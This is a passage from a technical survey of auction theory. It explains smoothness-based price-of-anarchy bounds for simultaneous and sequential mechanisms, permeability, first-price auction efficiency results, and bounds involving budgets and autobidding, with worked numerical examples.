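For example, a traveller will visit either Rome or Oslo, and four sellers each offer a ticket to a different concert. The two Rome concerts are worth 6 and 4 to the traveller, and the two Oslo concerts are worth 5 each. One additive function counts only the Rome tickets, the other counts only the Oslo tickets, and the traveller's value for a set of tickets is the larger total. A *unit-demand* bidder, who benefits only from its best item, also fits the definition, with one additive function for each item.

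XOS valuations need not have diminishing returns. If the traveller already holds one Oslo ticket, the second Rome ticket adds no value on its own, but it adds 4 if the traveller also has the first Rome ticket.

Syrgkanis and Tardos prove that a valuation is XOS exactly when it is fractionally subadditive across mechanisms. Fractional subadditivity means that if weighted outcome lists include each part of $x_i$ with a total weight of at least 1, then the weighted sum of their values is at least $v_i(x_i)$. For example, the three possible pairs of three items, each with weight one half, include each item with a total weight of 1. If every pair is worth 2, the full set is worth at most 3.

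The condition restricts only how values combine *across* mechanisms. Within one mechanism, a bidder may still need all nine licences that a seller offers and get no value from just eight. If values across mechanisms are subadditive but not XOS, an XOS valuation approximates them within a factor of $H_m = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$, where $m$ is the number of mechanisms. The composed bound worsens by that factor, which is about 5.2 for 100 mechanisms.

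### Simultaneous mechanisms

If every mechanism is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth and every bidder's valuation is XOS across mechanisms, then the mechanisms together form one $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth mechanism (the simultaneous composition theorem). The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\max(1,\mu)/\lambda$, however many mechanisms there are.

In the proof, each bidder replaces its valuation with a simpler one. Let $x^*$ be an optimal allocation, and let $v_{ij}^*$ be the parts of the additive function that gives bidder $i$'s maximum at $x_i^*$. Then

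$$v_i(x_i^*) = \sum_j v_{ij}^*(x_i^{*j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_i(x_i) \ge \sum_j v_{ij}^*(x_i^j)\ \text{ for every } x_i.$$

The additive function equals the bidder's value at the optimal allocation and never exceeds the bidder's value at any other allocation. In each mechanism $j$, the bidder plays the deviation that smoothness prescribes for a bidder whose whole valuation is $v_{ij}^*$. If the deviations are random, the bidder draws them independently.

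Because the additive function never overstates the value, the bidder's real utility is at least the sum of the utilities it would have with these simpler valuations. Within mechanism $j$, smoothness bounds their sum over the bidders. Adding up the mechanisms gives

$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ \ge\ \sum_j \Big(\lambda \sum_i v_{ij}^*(x_i^{*j}) - \mu\,\text{Rev}_j(b)\Big) \ =\ \lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) - \mu\,\text{Rev}(b).$$

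The last step uses the fact that the additive function is exact at $x^*$.

The theorem's one technical requirement is that each mechanism also be smooth for the simpler valuations $v_{ij}^*$. The general construction gives a bidder a positive value for one exact outcome and zero for all others. Such a valuation would be strange in an auction of advertising positions, where a higher position is at least as good as a lower one. Syrgkanis and Tardos show that if a bidder's valuation never falls when an outcome improves, the simpler valuations can have the same property.

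### Two first-price auctions

In the earlier example, two unit-demand bidders compete for items $a$ and $b$ in separate first-price auctions. The best assignment gives $b$ to bidder 1 and $a$ to bidder 2, for a welfare of 17. Bidder 1 therefore acts as if $b$ were worth 9 and $a$ were worth nothing, and bidder 2 acts as if $a$ were worth 8 and $b$ were worth nothing. Each uses the random first-price bid on the item assigned to it and bids zero on the other.

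| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $a$ | 10 | 8 |
| Value of $b$ | 9 | 2 |
| Current bid on $a$ | 4 | 2 |
| Current bid on $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| Current utility | 6 | 1 |
| Target | $b$ | $a$ |
| Range of the random bid | 0 to 5.69 | 0 to 5.06 |
| Expected utility after deviating | 4.69 | 1.06 |

The deviations earn 5.75 in total. The theorem guarantees at least $0.632 \times 17$ minus the current revenue of 5, which is also 5.75. Bidder 2 would gain slightly by deviating, so the current bids are not an equilibrium.

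The same calculation works for any number of items and any XOS valuations, so separate first-price auctions have a price of anarchy of at most 1.58. Greedy auctions compose in the same way. If many sellers each offer nine items through the square-root greedy auction, and each bidder wants one known bundle from each seller, then each auction has an approximation ratio of at most 3, and the price of anarchy for the whole market is at most $3/(1 - e^{-3}) \approx 3.16$.

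Weak smoothness also carries over with the same constants, so simultaneous second-price auctions have a price of anarchy of at most 2 if nobody overbids. Two auctions are enough to reach this bound. Suppose two unit-demand bidders compete for items $a$ and $b$. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 2 and $b$ at 1, and bidder 2 values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2. Each bids 1 on the item it values less and 0 on the other, so each wins its less-valued item for free and earns 1. Switching to the other item would give a bidder a value of 2 at a price of 1, so neither gains by switching. Welfare is 2, while the optimum is 4.

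### Mechanisms in sequence

When auctions take place one after another, bidders can react to what happened earlier. A strategy is then a plan that specifies an action in each auction for every history the bidder might observe. Syrgkanis and Tardos prove a composition theorem for this case too, but for a narrower class of valuations:

$$v_i(x_i) = \max_j v_i^j(x_i^j).$$

The bidder benefits only from the mechanism that gives it the best outcome, though its preferences within that mechanism can again be complicated. If every mechanism is $(\lambda, \mu)$-smooth, the sequence is $(\lambda, \mu + 1)$-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most $(\mu+1)/\lambda$.

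Each bidder's target is the mechanism that gives it the most value in the optimal allocation. The bidder follows its current plan until the target arrives, then plays the target's smoothness deviation and takes no further part. The other bidders see no change before the target mechanism, so they act in it as they would have without the deviation, and smoothness applies to those actions.

While it waits, the bidder may win and pay for things it does not need. Winning them cannot reduce the value of the target, because only the best outcome counts, and the payments are at most what the bidder pays under its current plan. Summing over bidders, these earlier payments cost at most $\text{Rev}(b)$:

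$$\sum_i u_i(b_i^*, b_{-i}) \ \ge\ \underbrace{\lambda\,\text{OPT}(v) - \mu\,\text{Rev}(b)}_{\text{from the target mechanisms}} \ -\ \underbrace{\text{Rev}(b)}_{\text{earlier payments}}.$$

(The proof in the paper's appendix prints $1+\mu$ in the inequality for each single mechanism as well, which would count the extra 1 twice. Smoothness gives $\mu$ there, and the theorem is correct as stated.)

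In the two-item example, suppose the auction for $a$ comes first and the plans lead to the same bids as in the table. Bidder 1 must now win $a$ for 4 before it can pursue $b$, so its guaranteed utility falls from 4.69 to 0.69. Bidder 2 still earns 1.06 because its target comes first.

The theorem holds whatever bidders learn between auctions, whether they see every bid or only their own results, and even if some see more than others. Combined with the theorem for simultaneous auctions, it also covers a series of rounds, each with several auctions.

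| Payment rule for each item | Simultaneous bound, XOS bidders | Sequential bound, unit-demand bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 1.58 | 3.16 |
| All-pay | 2 | 4 |
| Second-price, no overbidding | 2 | 2 |

The smoothness proof for the second-price auction does not use revenue, so its revenue coefficient $\mu_1$ starts at 0. The earlier payments raise $\mu_1$ to 1, but the bound $\mu_2 + \max(1, \mu_1)$ stays at 2 because the maximum is 1 in both cases.

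For bidders with fixed budgets, Syrgkanis and Tardos compare welfare with an optimum that counts each bidder's value only up to its budget. The simultaneous bounds carry over to this benchmark for almost all the auctions they study. The sequential proof fails because a bidder waiting for its target might spend its whole budget before the target arrives.

### Permeability of the whole market

Dütting and Kesselheim state that their characterisation also applies to simultaneous and sequential compositions of single-parameter mechanisms. For pay-your-bid mechanisms, the two composition theorems give the upper bounds. Let $\gamma$ be the highest permeability among the mechanisms. With the random bid from before, every mechanism is smooth with $\lambda = \beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ and $\mu = \gamma\beta$, for the same $\beta$.

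For simultaneous mechanisms, $\beta = 1/\gamma$ again gives the bound $\gamma/(1 - e^{-\gamma})$. By this measure, the market is no worse than its worst mechanism, and it cannot be better, because the bidders might want only what that mechanism offers. One seller who uses an algorithm with high permeability therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole market, even if all the others use algorithms with low permeability.

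For sequential mechanisms, keeping $\beta = 1/\gamma$ would double the bound, but another choice does much better. Writing $x$ for $1/\beta$, the bound is

$$\frac{\mu + 1}{\lambda} = \frac{\gamma + x}{1 - e^{-x}}.$$

It is lowest when $e^x = \gamma + 1 + x$, and its value there is $\gamma + 1 + x$.

| Highest permeability $\gamma$ | Simultaneous | Sequential, $\beta = 1/\gamma$ | Sequential, best $\beta$ |
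|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3.16 | 6.31 | 5.75 |
| 10 | 10.0005 | 20.001 | 13.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 105.66 |

Holding the auctions in sequence adds little to a bound that is already large, because $x$ grows only like the logarithm of $\gamma$. With $\beta = 1/\gamma$, the earlier payments raise the revenue coefficient from $\gamma\beta = 1$ to 2. When $\beta$ is larger, $\gamma\beta$ is also larger, so adding 1 matters less.

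Hartline and colleagues prove a simultaneous composition theorem directly for competitive efficiency, the reciprocal of permeability. Their bidders are unit-demand in a stricter sense than before, since each has the same value for being served whichever mechanism serves it. A bidder may take part in several mechanisms at once and pays in each one it wins.

Because a bidder can pay twice for the same service, the bid alone no longer measures what service costs. Hartline and colleagues instead divide the expected total payment by the probability of service. If a bidder bids 3 in each of two auctions and wins each independently with probability one half, it expects to pay 3 and gets service three quarters of the time, so the price per unit of service is 4. Bidding in only one auction lowers the price to 3 but also lowers the probability of service to one half.

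The proof uses the fact that the lowest cost of getting a given chance of service is no higher in the whole market than in any one mechanism, and that total revenue is the sum of the mechanisms' revenues. So if revenue in each mechanism is at least a $1/\gamma$ share of the relevant prices, the same is true for the whole market.

This version requires that values be independent and that bids reveal nothing about other bidders' values. Hartline and colleagues summarise this condition as independently distributed bids. They did not need it for a single pay-your-bid mechanism, but here it rules out the inefficient equilibria that simultaneous auctions can have when values are correlated. The welfare bound is $\gamma e/(e-1)$, as for a single mechanism. Their method also bounds revenue. With suitable reserve prices and a standard regularity condition on the value distributions, the optimal revenue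 is at most $2\gamma e/(e-1)$ times the equilibrium revenue.

### Complements across mechanisms

The XOS condition excludes bidders who need items from several sellers together. Suppose 100 sellers hold separate first-price auctions, and one bidder values the full set of 100 items at 100 and anything less at zero. A second bidder, who has no use for the items, bids 1 on a randomly chosen item, and there are no other bids.

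The first bidder could win everything at a profit if it knew which item the rival bid on, but a smoothness deviation cannot depend on the rival's bids. If the bidder bids more than 1 on $k$ of the items, it always wins those $k$ and pays more than $k$ for them. It gets the full set only if the rival's item is among them, which has probability $k/100$, so its expected value is at most $k$ and no deviation is profitable.

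The optimum is 100 and the revenue is 1, so smoothness requires $0 \ge 100\lambda - \mu$. Therefore, no smoothness proof can give a bound below 100 for these auctions together, although each one alone has a bound of 1.58. A single seller with all 100 items could use the square-root greedy auction and get a bound of about 10, because the bidder could then bid on the whole set.

The argument limits what proofs can guarantee, but it does not construct an equilibrium with this loss. Much of the loss does occur in equilibrium, however, because Roughgarden's communication-based lower bound of nearly $\sqrt m$ for general valuations also applies to separate auctions.

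### Bidders who want several items in sequence

The sequential theorem also fails for simpler preferences. Suppose two first-price auctions run one after the other. Bidder A has an additive valuation and values the first item at 9 and the second at 5. Bidder U is unit-demand and values either item at 5.

If A wins the first item, U still wants the second and will bid up to 5 for it, so A earns nothing from it. If U wins the first item, it doesn't want the second, so A gets the second for free and earns 5. Winning the first item is therefore worth only $9 - 5 = 4$ to A. In equilibrium both bid 4 on the first item, and U wins the tie. Welfare is 10, while giving both items to A would yield 14.

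A gives up the first item to keep U out of the second auction. The theorem's deviation cannot correct this, because A's optimal allocation includes both items. If A deviates in the first auction, U behaves differently in the second, so the smoothness inequality no longer applies to the bids A will face there.

The loss in this example is modest, but *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) shows that when every bidder is either additive or unit-demand, the price of anarchy can grow linearly with the smaller of the number of items and the number of bidders. Both kinds of valuation are XOS, so selling the same items in simultaneous first-price auctions would give a bound of 1.58.

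### Bidders who do not know where they will be admitted

*Smoothness for Simultaneous Composition of Mechanisms with Admission* (Hoefer, Kesselheim and Kodric, 2015) studies a repeated market in which each mechanism is available to each bidder only with a certain probability in each round. One application is a wireless device that can use some channels only part of the time.

The theorem of Syrgkanis and Tardos applies if bidders see which mechanisms admit them before they bid and these admissions are independent across bidders. The admissions are then part of each bidder's private information. But a bidder would need a separate set of bids for every combination of available mechanisms, and 20 mechanisms have more than a million combinations. Hoefer and colleagues instead let each bidder run one no-regret algorithm over all the rounds and ignore the admissions when bidding.

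The deviations in the proof must then ignore the admissions too. For each mechanism separately, the bidder assumes that this mechanism will admit it, draws all the other admissions at random, and submits the bid an informed bidder would make there. Each bid taken alone has the same distribution as an informed bidder's, so expected payments are also the same. But the bids may be inconsistent with each other, because the bidder may be following different plans in different mechanisms.

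The *correlation gap* measures the resulting loss. It is the largest ratio of the expected value of coordinated outcomes to that of independent outcomes with the same individual probabilities. Suppose a bidder needs any one of ten items. Coordinated bids could win exactly one item every time, with each item equally likely. If the bidder wins each item independently with the same probability, $1/10$, it wins nothing about 35% of the time. For submodular valuations, which have diminishing returns, the gap is at most $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$.

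With independent admissions, the price of anarchy is therefore at most 1.58 times the usual composed bound. For first-price auctions and submodular valuations, this gives $1.58^2 \approx 2.50$. Hoefer and colleagues also consider mechanisms that admit either every bidder or none in each round. Admissions are then correlated across bidders, and the proof needs extra steps that raise the bound for first-price auctions to about 15.8. Both bounds still hold if some bidders take the admissions into account.

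No constant bound holds for XOS valuations, even with a single bidder. In the counterexample of Hoefer and colleagues, $m = k^2$ items form $k$ groups of $k$. The bidder's value is twice the number of items it wins from its best group. Each item is available with probability $1/k$, and the bidder must bid at least 1 to win it.

With $k = 10$, an informed bidder would choose the group with the most available items, which has 2.6 on average, and get a value of 5.2. An uninformed bidder has to choose its groups in advance. Its best plan, bidding 1 on every item in two groups, gives an expected value of about 3.0 at an expected cost of 2. Bidding on all ten groups would match the informed bidder's value but cost 10.

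With a million items in 1,000 groups, the informed bidder's value rises to about 11, while the uninformed bidder's stays at about 3. The price of anarchy in this example grows in proportion to $\log m / \log\log m$, although each auction alone loses at most a factor of 2.

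## How close are smoothness bounds to the true loss?

A smoothness bound combines the loss from the allocation algorithm with the loss from bidders not knowing their critical bids when they bid. In *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014), Hartline and colleagues introduced a way to measure the two separately, which lets us compare each with the losses in actual equilibria.

### Two sources of loss

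Permeability $\gamma$ measures the algorithm's part. For the bidders' part, Hartline and colleagues define *individual efficiency* as the largest $\eta$ for which every bidder's expected utility $u$, expected critical bid and value satisfy

$$u + \mathbf{E}[\tau] \ \ge\ \eta\,v .$$

In a pure equilibrium of a deterministic pay-your-bid mechanism, a bidder knows its critical bid and could win by bidding just above it, so $u \ge v - \tau$ and $\eta = 1$. Hartline illustrates this with the earlier first-price auction in which bidders with values 10, 20 and 30 bid 10, 20 and 20. Every critical bid is 20 and the utilities are 0, 0 and 10, so utility plus critical bid is 20, 20 and 30, which is at least the bidder's value in each case.

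Now suppose the bidder with value 30 faces a critical bid that is equally likely to be 0 or 20, and wins ties. A bid of 0 earns 15 on average and a bid of 20 earns 10, so the bidder bids 0. Adding the average critical bid of 10 to the bidder's average earnings of 15 gives 25, or 83% of the value. If the rival who bids 20 also values the item at 20, the missing 5 is a real loss of welfare, because half the time that rival wins an item worth 10 more to the other bidder.

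To bound the worst case, we can reuse Lucier and Borodin's inequality, which shows that a bidder who earns little must face high critical bids. It gives $u + \mathbf{E}[\tau] \ge v - u\ln(v/u)$. The right side is smallest at $u = v/e$, where it equals $(1 - 1/e)v$. Individual efficiency under the pay-your-bid rule is therefore at least $1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$, however uncertain the critical bid is.

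In an all-pay auction, let $t(x)$ be the lowest bid that wins with probability at least $x$. A bidder could pay $t(x)$ for that chance, so $u \ge vx - t(x)$. The expected critical bid is the integral of $t$ from 0 to 1, and hence

$$\mathbf{E}[\tau] \ \ge\ \int_{u/v}^{1} (vx - u)\,dx \ =\ \frac v2 - u + \frac{u^2}{2v}.$$

This gives $\eta = 1/2$.

To combine the two measures, fix the values and let $S$ be an optimal set. Summing the individual-efficiency inequality over $S$ and applying permeability gives

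$$\eta\,\text{OPT}(v) \ \le\ \sum_i u_i + \mathbf{E}\Big[\sum_{i \in S}\tau_i\Big] \ \le\ \sum_i u_i + \gamma\,\mathbf{E}[\text{Rev}] \ \le\ \gamma\,W,$$

where $W$ is expected welfare. The price of anarchy is therefore at most $\gamma/\eta$.

With random values, a bidder may belong to the optimal set only some of the time. Hartline and colleagues then compare the bidder's probability of belonging to it with the cost of winning with the same probability. This works for pay-your-bid mechanisms even if values are correlated. In an all-pay auction, a small chance of winning can be cheap without giving the bidder any utility. If a bid of $b$ wins with probability $b$ and the bidder's value is 1, every bid gives an expected utility of zero, and the area under the price curve up to a probability of 0.1 is 0.005. The all-pay bound of $2\gamma$ therefore requires independent values.

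For Bayes–Nash equilibria, separating the losses gives a looser bound than adjusting the deviation to $\gamma$. But the separation shows that bidders' uncertainty contributes a factor of at most 1.58 to the loss, while the algorithm's factor has no such limit. It also shows that the bound weakens only slightly when bidders make small mistakes. If each bidder earns at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the utility of its best fixed bid, $\eta$ falls by at most a factor of $1 - \varepsilon$.

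### When the loss from the algorithm is real

In the auction of 100 items with one whole-set bidder, permeability was 100 even though every pure equilibrium was efficient. Adding a second whole-set bidder created an inefficient equilibrium. Hartline and colleagues describe a general version of this step, which they credit to Dütting and Kesselheim.

The construction starts with bids $b$ and a feasible set $S$ whose critical bids sum to $\gamma$ times the sum of the accepted bids. Each winner gets a duplicate who wants the same bundle and makes the same bid, and both value the bundle at that bid. Each loser in $S$ has a value equal to its critical bid, and everyone else has a value equal to their current bid.

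These bids are a pure equilibrium if the algorithm accepts the highest of several bids for the same bundle and the duplicates leave the other critical bids unchanged. A winner that bid less would lose to its duplicate, and a loser could win only by paying at least its value. Equilibrium welfare is the sum of the accepted bids, and the values of the members of $S$ add up to at least $\gamma$ times that sum.

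So if duplicates of any bidder may appear, the price of anarchy over pure equilibria is exactly $\gamma$. With randomised bids or unknown values, it lies between $\gamma$ and the smoothness bound $\gamma/(1 - e^{-\gamma})$. For the square-root greedy auction of 100 items, these bounds are 10 and 10.0005, so a better analysis could barely lower the upper bound.

The difference matters more for small $\gamma$. Smoothness cannot prove that greedy auctions have a pure price of anarchy of at most their approximation ratio $\alpha$. With a single item, $\alpha = 1$ and all pure equilibria are efficient, but the best bound from smoothness is 1.58.

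If the algorithm randomises, even a pure equilibrium can lose a factor of 1.58, because bidders are uncertain about their critical bids even though they know one another's bids. Hartline and colleagues construct a mechanism with $\gamma = 1$ where this happens.

### The worst first-price auction with correlated values

For one item, the smoothness bound of 1.58 is exact if values may be correlated. Hartline and colleagues present an example by Syrgkanis with one strong and two weak bidders. The strong bidder always values the item at 1. The weak bidders share a random value $w$ between 0 and $1 - 1/e$, with

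$$\Pr[w \le z] = \frac{1}{e(1 - z)} .$$

Both weak bidders bid $w$, and neither can gain by outbidding the other, because they would pay more than the item is worth. A strong bidder who bids $z$ in this range earns $1 - z$ with probability $1/(e(1-z))$, so the expected payoff is $1/e$ for every such $z$. Bidding 0 is therefore an equilibrium strategy if the strong bidder wins ties.

The strong bidder wins only when $w = 0$, which has probability $1/e \approx 0.368$. The weak winners contribute an average value of $1 - 2/e \approx 0.264$. Average total welfare is about 0.632 instead of 1.

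A smoothness proof includes the revenue from the winner but leaves out any value above the payment that the deviation argument has not already covered. Nothing is left out in this example, because competition among the weak bidders leaves them with no surplus. For this to hold at every $w$, the weak bidders must all have the same value, so the example needs correlated values.

### What independence adds

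With independent values, a weak bidder does not know how high its rivals' values are and usually bids below its own value, so if it wins, it pays less than the item is worth to it. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) was the first paper to use this to improve on the smoothness bound.

Suppose bidder $j$ outbids bidder $i$, so $b_j > b_i$. In equilibrium, $i$ does not want to switch to $b_j$, and $j$ does not want to switch to $b_i$. When bids are independent, both bidders have the same chance of beating all the *other* bidders with a given bid. That chance cancels when we combine the two conditions, leaving

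$$\frac{v_j - b_j}{v_j - b_i} \ \ge\ q\,\frac{v_i - b_j}{v_i - b_i},$$

where $q$ is the probability that bidder $i$ bids at most $b_i$.

For example, suppose bidder $i$ has a value of 10 and bids 4, and bidder $j$ wins with a bid of 5. If 4 is the median of bidder $i$'s bids, $j$'s value must be at least 5.71. If $i$ bids 4 or less 90% of the time, $j$'s value must be at least 8. A smoothness proof would use only the payment of 5. By adding up these improvements over all values and bidders, Hoy and colleagues showed that the auction achieves at least 74.3% of the optimum, so its price of anarchy is at most 1.35.

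Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, found the exact answer, which is about 1.157. Instead of solving for the bids that follow from given values, they start from bids and recover the values. If a bidder's rivals all bid at most $b$ with probability $G(b)$, the bidder chooses $b$ to maximise $(v - b)G(b)$. Its value must therefore be

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{G'(b)} .$$

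Jin and Lu then transform an arbitrary equilibrium in many small steps, none of which improves its efficiency ratio, until it has one strong bidder with a value of 1 and a very large number of identical weak bidders. Each weak bidder is unlikely to win, but together they provide the competition that came from correlation in the previous example.

The worst case can be checked directly. Let $t$ run from 1 to 2, and write each bid as $b = 1 - t^2e^{2-2t}$, so that bids run from 0 to about 0.459. The equilibrium then has these properties:

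| Quantity | At a general $t$ | At the highest bid, $t = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the strong bidder bids at most $b$ | $t^2/4$ | 1 |
| Probability that all weak bidders bid at most $b$ | $4e^{2t-4}/t^2$ | 1 |
| Value of a weak bidder who bids $b$ | $1 - te^{2-2t}$ | 0.729 |

The strong bidder earns $4/e^2 \approx 0.541$ from every bid in the range, so it is willing to randomise. When a weak bidder wins with bid $b$, the loss of welfare is $te^{2-2t}$. Multiplying this by the chance that the strong bidder has bid less, and averaging over the highest weak bid, gives

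$$\int_1^2 \frac{2(t-1)}{e^2}\,dt \ =\ \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 0.135 .$$

Welfare is therefore $1 - 1/e^2 \approx 0.865$. A weak bidder wins about a third of the time, but one who pays 0.459 has a value of 0.729, compared with only 0.459 in the correlated example.

### Other equilibria and several items

*Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) studies first-price auctions in which bidders know one another's values. Correlated equilibria are fully efficient, even when bidders overbid. Coarse correlated equilibria can be inefficient, but they achieve at least 81% of the optimum if nobody overbids, and this bound is tight. The smoothness bound is 1.58 in every row of the table below.

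| Values in a single-item first-price auction | Equilibrium | Exact price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Known to all | Mixed Nash or correlated | 1 |
| Known to all | Coarse correlated, no overbidding | 1.23 |
| Private and independent | Bayes–Nash | 1.157 |
| Private, possibly correlated | Bayes–Nash | 1.58 |

These improvements for one item do not carry over to simultaneous auctions. In Roughgarden and colleagues' example, two bidders each pick one of two items at random. They extend it to $n$ bidders and $n$ items, a case that Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber analysed in 1979. Each item goes unsold with probability $(1 - 1/n)^n$, which approaches $1/e$ as $n$ grows. The price of anarchy approaches 1.58, so the smoothness bound is exact here even though all values are known. The loss occurs because bidders fail to coordinate, so a better estimate of the winners' values would not reduce it.

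### Large markets

*The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues, 2015) shows that a market's size alone does not remove the incentive to shade bids, even when there are many small bidders and each has little effect on prices.

In their example, $k$ bidders compete for $k$ identical units, and each bidder wants up to two. The highest losing bid sets a uniform price for every unit. A bidder's value for its first unit is the higher of two random draws between 2 and 3, and its value for the second is the lower draw. Suppose every bidder bids its true value for the first unit and zero for the second. The price is then zero. To win a second unit, a bidder would have to bid at least 2, which would raise the price of both its units to at least 2. It would pay at least 4 more for a second unit worth at most 3. Welfare per unit is about 2.67 instead of the optimal 2.75,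 however large $k$ is.

This problem disappears if each bidder fails to arrive with some small probability, because one bidder's extra demand then usually has almost no effect on the price. Feldman, Immorlica and colleagues prove that, under this condition, simultaneous uniform-price auctions for $m$ kinds of goods approach full efficiency as the numbers of bidders and units grow. The fraction of welfare lost shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The result requires independent valuations and a fixed limit on how many units of each good a bidder wants, but bidders may need several goods together. Without the large-market assumptions, welfare with such bidders can fall short of the optimum by a factor of order $\sqrt m$.

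The proof uses an *approximate utility*, which is what a bidder would expect to earn if its own bid did not affect prices. If approximate utilities satisfy a smoothness inequality and approach the bidders' actual utilities as the market grows, the smoothness bound holds in the limit.

When each bidder in a greedy auction wants copies of a bundle of at most $d$ items, random arrivals are not enough, because one bidder's absence can set off a chain of changes among bidders with overlapping bundles. With random supply, the price of anarchy converges to $d$, the algorithm's own approximation ratio, as the market grows. In the limit, the bound includes the loss from the greedy approximation but no additional loss from strategic bidding.

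### Bounds from bidding data

Permeability is a worst case over all possible bids, and the bids in a real auction may be much more favourable. An analyst can calculate both critical bids and revenue from an auction's records without knowing any bidder's value. *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* (2015) estimates the ratio between them from the observed bids and uses that ratio in place of the worst case.

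The paper applies this to a week of search-advertising auctions on Microsoft's BingAds for each of eleven search phrases. The estimates guarantee about 80% of optimal welfare on average, or a price of anarchy of 1.25. No finite worst-case bound exists for these auctions, because the scores BingAds used to rank advertisements differed from the measures of how likely users were to click on them. The estimates still assume that advertisers respond well to the competition they face, and apply only to the markets that produced the data.

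### Revenue with reserve prices

The same method can bound revenue if the seller sets suitable reserve prices. The proof replaces each bidder's value with its *virtual value*,

$$\phi(v) = v - \frac{1 - F(v)}{f(v)},$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the bidder's value and $f$ its density. For a value uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is $2v - 1$. Myerson (1981) proved that, with independent values, a mechanism's expected revenue equals the expected sum of its winners' virtual values. A seller should therefore exclude bidders with negative virtual values, which in the uniform case requires a reserve of 0.5.

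Hartline and colleagues assume that virtual values rise with values and that each bidder faces its own reserve of this kind. A bidder's virtual value is never more than its value, so the individual-efficiency inequality still holds when virtual values replace values. Its first term adds up to revenue over all bidders, and permeability limits the critical-bid term to $\gamma$ times revenue. The result is

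$$(1 + \gamma)\,\text{Rev} \ \ge\ \left(1 - \frac1e\right)\text{OptRev},$$

where $\text{OptRev}$ is the highest expected revenue that any mechanism can achieve. Hartline and colleagues simplify $1 + \gamma$ to $2\gamma$. For one item, both versions give a factor of 3.16. With $\gamma = 10$, the version with $1 + \gamma$ gives 17.4 and theirs gives 31.6.

The worst example they know of for one item loses only a factor of 2. One bidder always has a value of 1, and the other's value exceeds $z$ with probability $1/z$ for every $z \ge 1$. With reserves of 1, both bid 1 in equilibrium and revenue is 1. The seller could instead offer the item to the second bidder at a very high price $H$ and sell it to the first for 1 if the second refuses. Expected revenue would then be $2 - 1/H$, which approaches 2 as $H$ grows. The true worst case lies between 2 and 3.16.

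### Bidders with budgets or return targets

A bidder with a budget may be unable to afford the deviation in a smoothness proof. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) solve this in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* by having the bidder deviate only some of the time. Suppose a bidder has a budget of 10 and its share of the optimal allocation is worth 40. If the usual deviation costs at most 40 on average, the bidder can play it with probability 1/4 and otherwise stay out. The expected payment is then at most 10, and the bidder earns at least a quarter of what the usual deviation guarantees.

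They measure *liquid welfare*, which counts each bidder's expected value only up to its budget, both in equilibrium and in the optimum. Their bound for pay-your-bid mechanisms is

$$\frac{\max(1,\ \lambda + \mu)}{\lambda}$$

instead of $\max(1, \mu)/\lambda$. The additional $\lambda$ comes from bidders whose value has already reached their budget. They contribute as much to liquid welfare as they can, but the proof also uses their payments to cover other bidders' critical bids.

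For the first-price auction, the random bid has $\lambda = \beta(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$ and $\mu = \beta$. The best choice is now $\beta \approx 0.543$, where $\lambda + \mu = 1$, which gives a bound of 2.188. With a permeability of 10, the same calculation shows that budgets raise the bound from 10.0005 to about 11.

| Simultaneous auctions | Bound without budgets | Bound with budgets |
|---|---|---|
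| First-price, fractionally subadditive bidders | 1.58 | 2.188 |
| All-pay, fractionally subadditive bidders | 2 | 3 |
| Second-price, no overbidding | 2 | 2 |

The bounds for bidders with budgets cover coarse correlated equilibria. Kroll and colleagues show that 2.188 is exact for first-price auctions, which Colini-Baldeschi and others had already proved by a different method. For subadditive valuations, the first-price bound rises to 3, but the worst known example is still 2.188.

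In online advertising, software often bids for advertisers who want to pay less than the value they receive. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) adapts smoothness to first-price auctions with several types of bidder. Each type has its own $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and deviations must keep payments below value on average, whatever the other bidders bid. As in the original theory, proving smoothness for one auction gives a bound for many auctions run simultaneously.

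### Do equilibria exist, and can bidders find them?

A bound on the price of anarchy is of little use if an auction has no equilibrium. With one item and independent values, a first-price auction always has a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under a suitable tie-breaking rule, but it may have infinitely many. Jin and Lu show how sensitive these equilibria are to small changes. If one bidder always has a value of 2 and the other's value is uniform between 0 and 1, the first can bid 1 and always win, which is efficient. If the first bidder's value falls to 1, no equilibrium is pure or fully efficient. In one equilibrium, the first bidder randomises its bid between 0.5 and 0.75, and a rival with a value of 0.75 bids 2/3 and wins 55% of the time.

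The worst equilibrium may be unrepresentative, so researchers also study the *price of stability*, the loss in the best equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) reports that, for the single-item auction with private values, researchers have now found tight bounds on both measures.

Finding an equilibrium is a separate problem. In 2022, Jin and Lu knew of no efficient algorithm for computing even an approximate equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction from the value distributions. For simultaneous first-price auctions, Hoy and colleagues cite a result by Cai and Papadimitriou that gives computational reasons why equilibria are hard to characterise.

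With automated bidding, it is again unclear whether an equilibrium exists, because a tiny change in a bid can abruptly change what a bidder wins and pays. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) smooths the inputs to the auction so that expected values and payments are well defined, and uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists. It also proves that the price of anarchy is at most 2, using an argument similar to a smoothness proof.

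Bidders who cannot compute an equilibrium may still learn from repeated play. The smoothness bounds apply while these bidders are still learning, but Jin and Lu's bound of 1.157 applies only to Bayes–Nash equilibria with independent values.

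## Why not use a truthful auction or posted prices instead?

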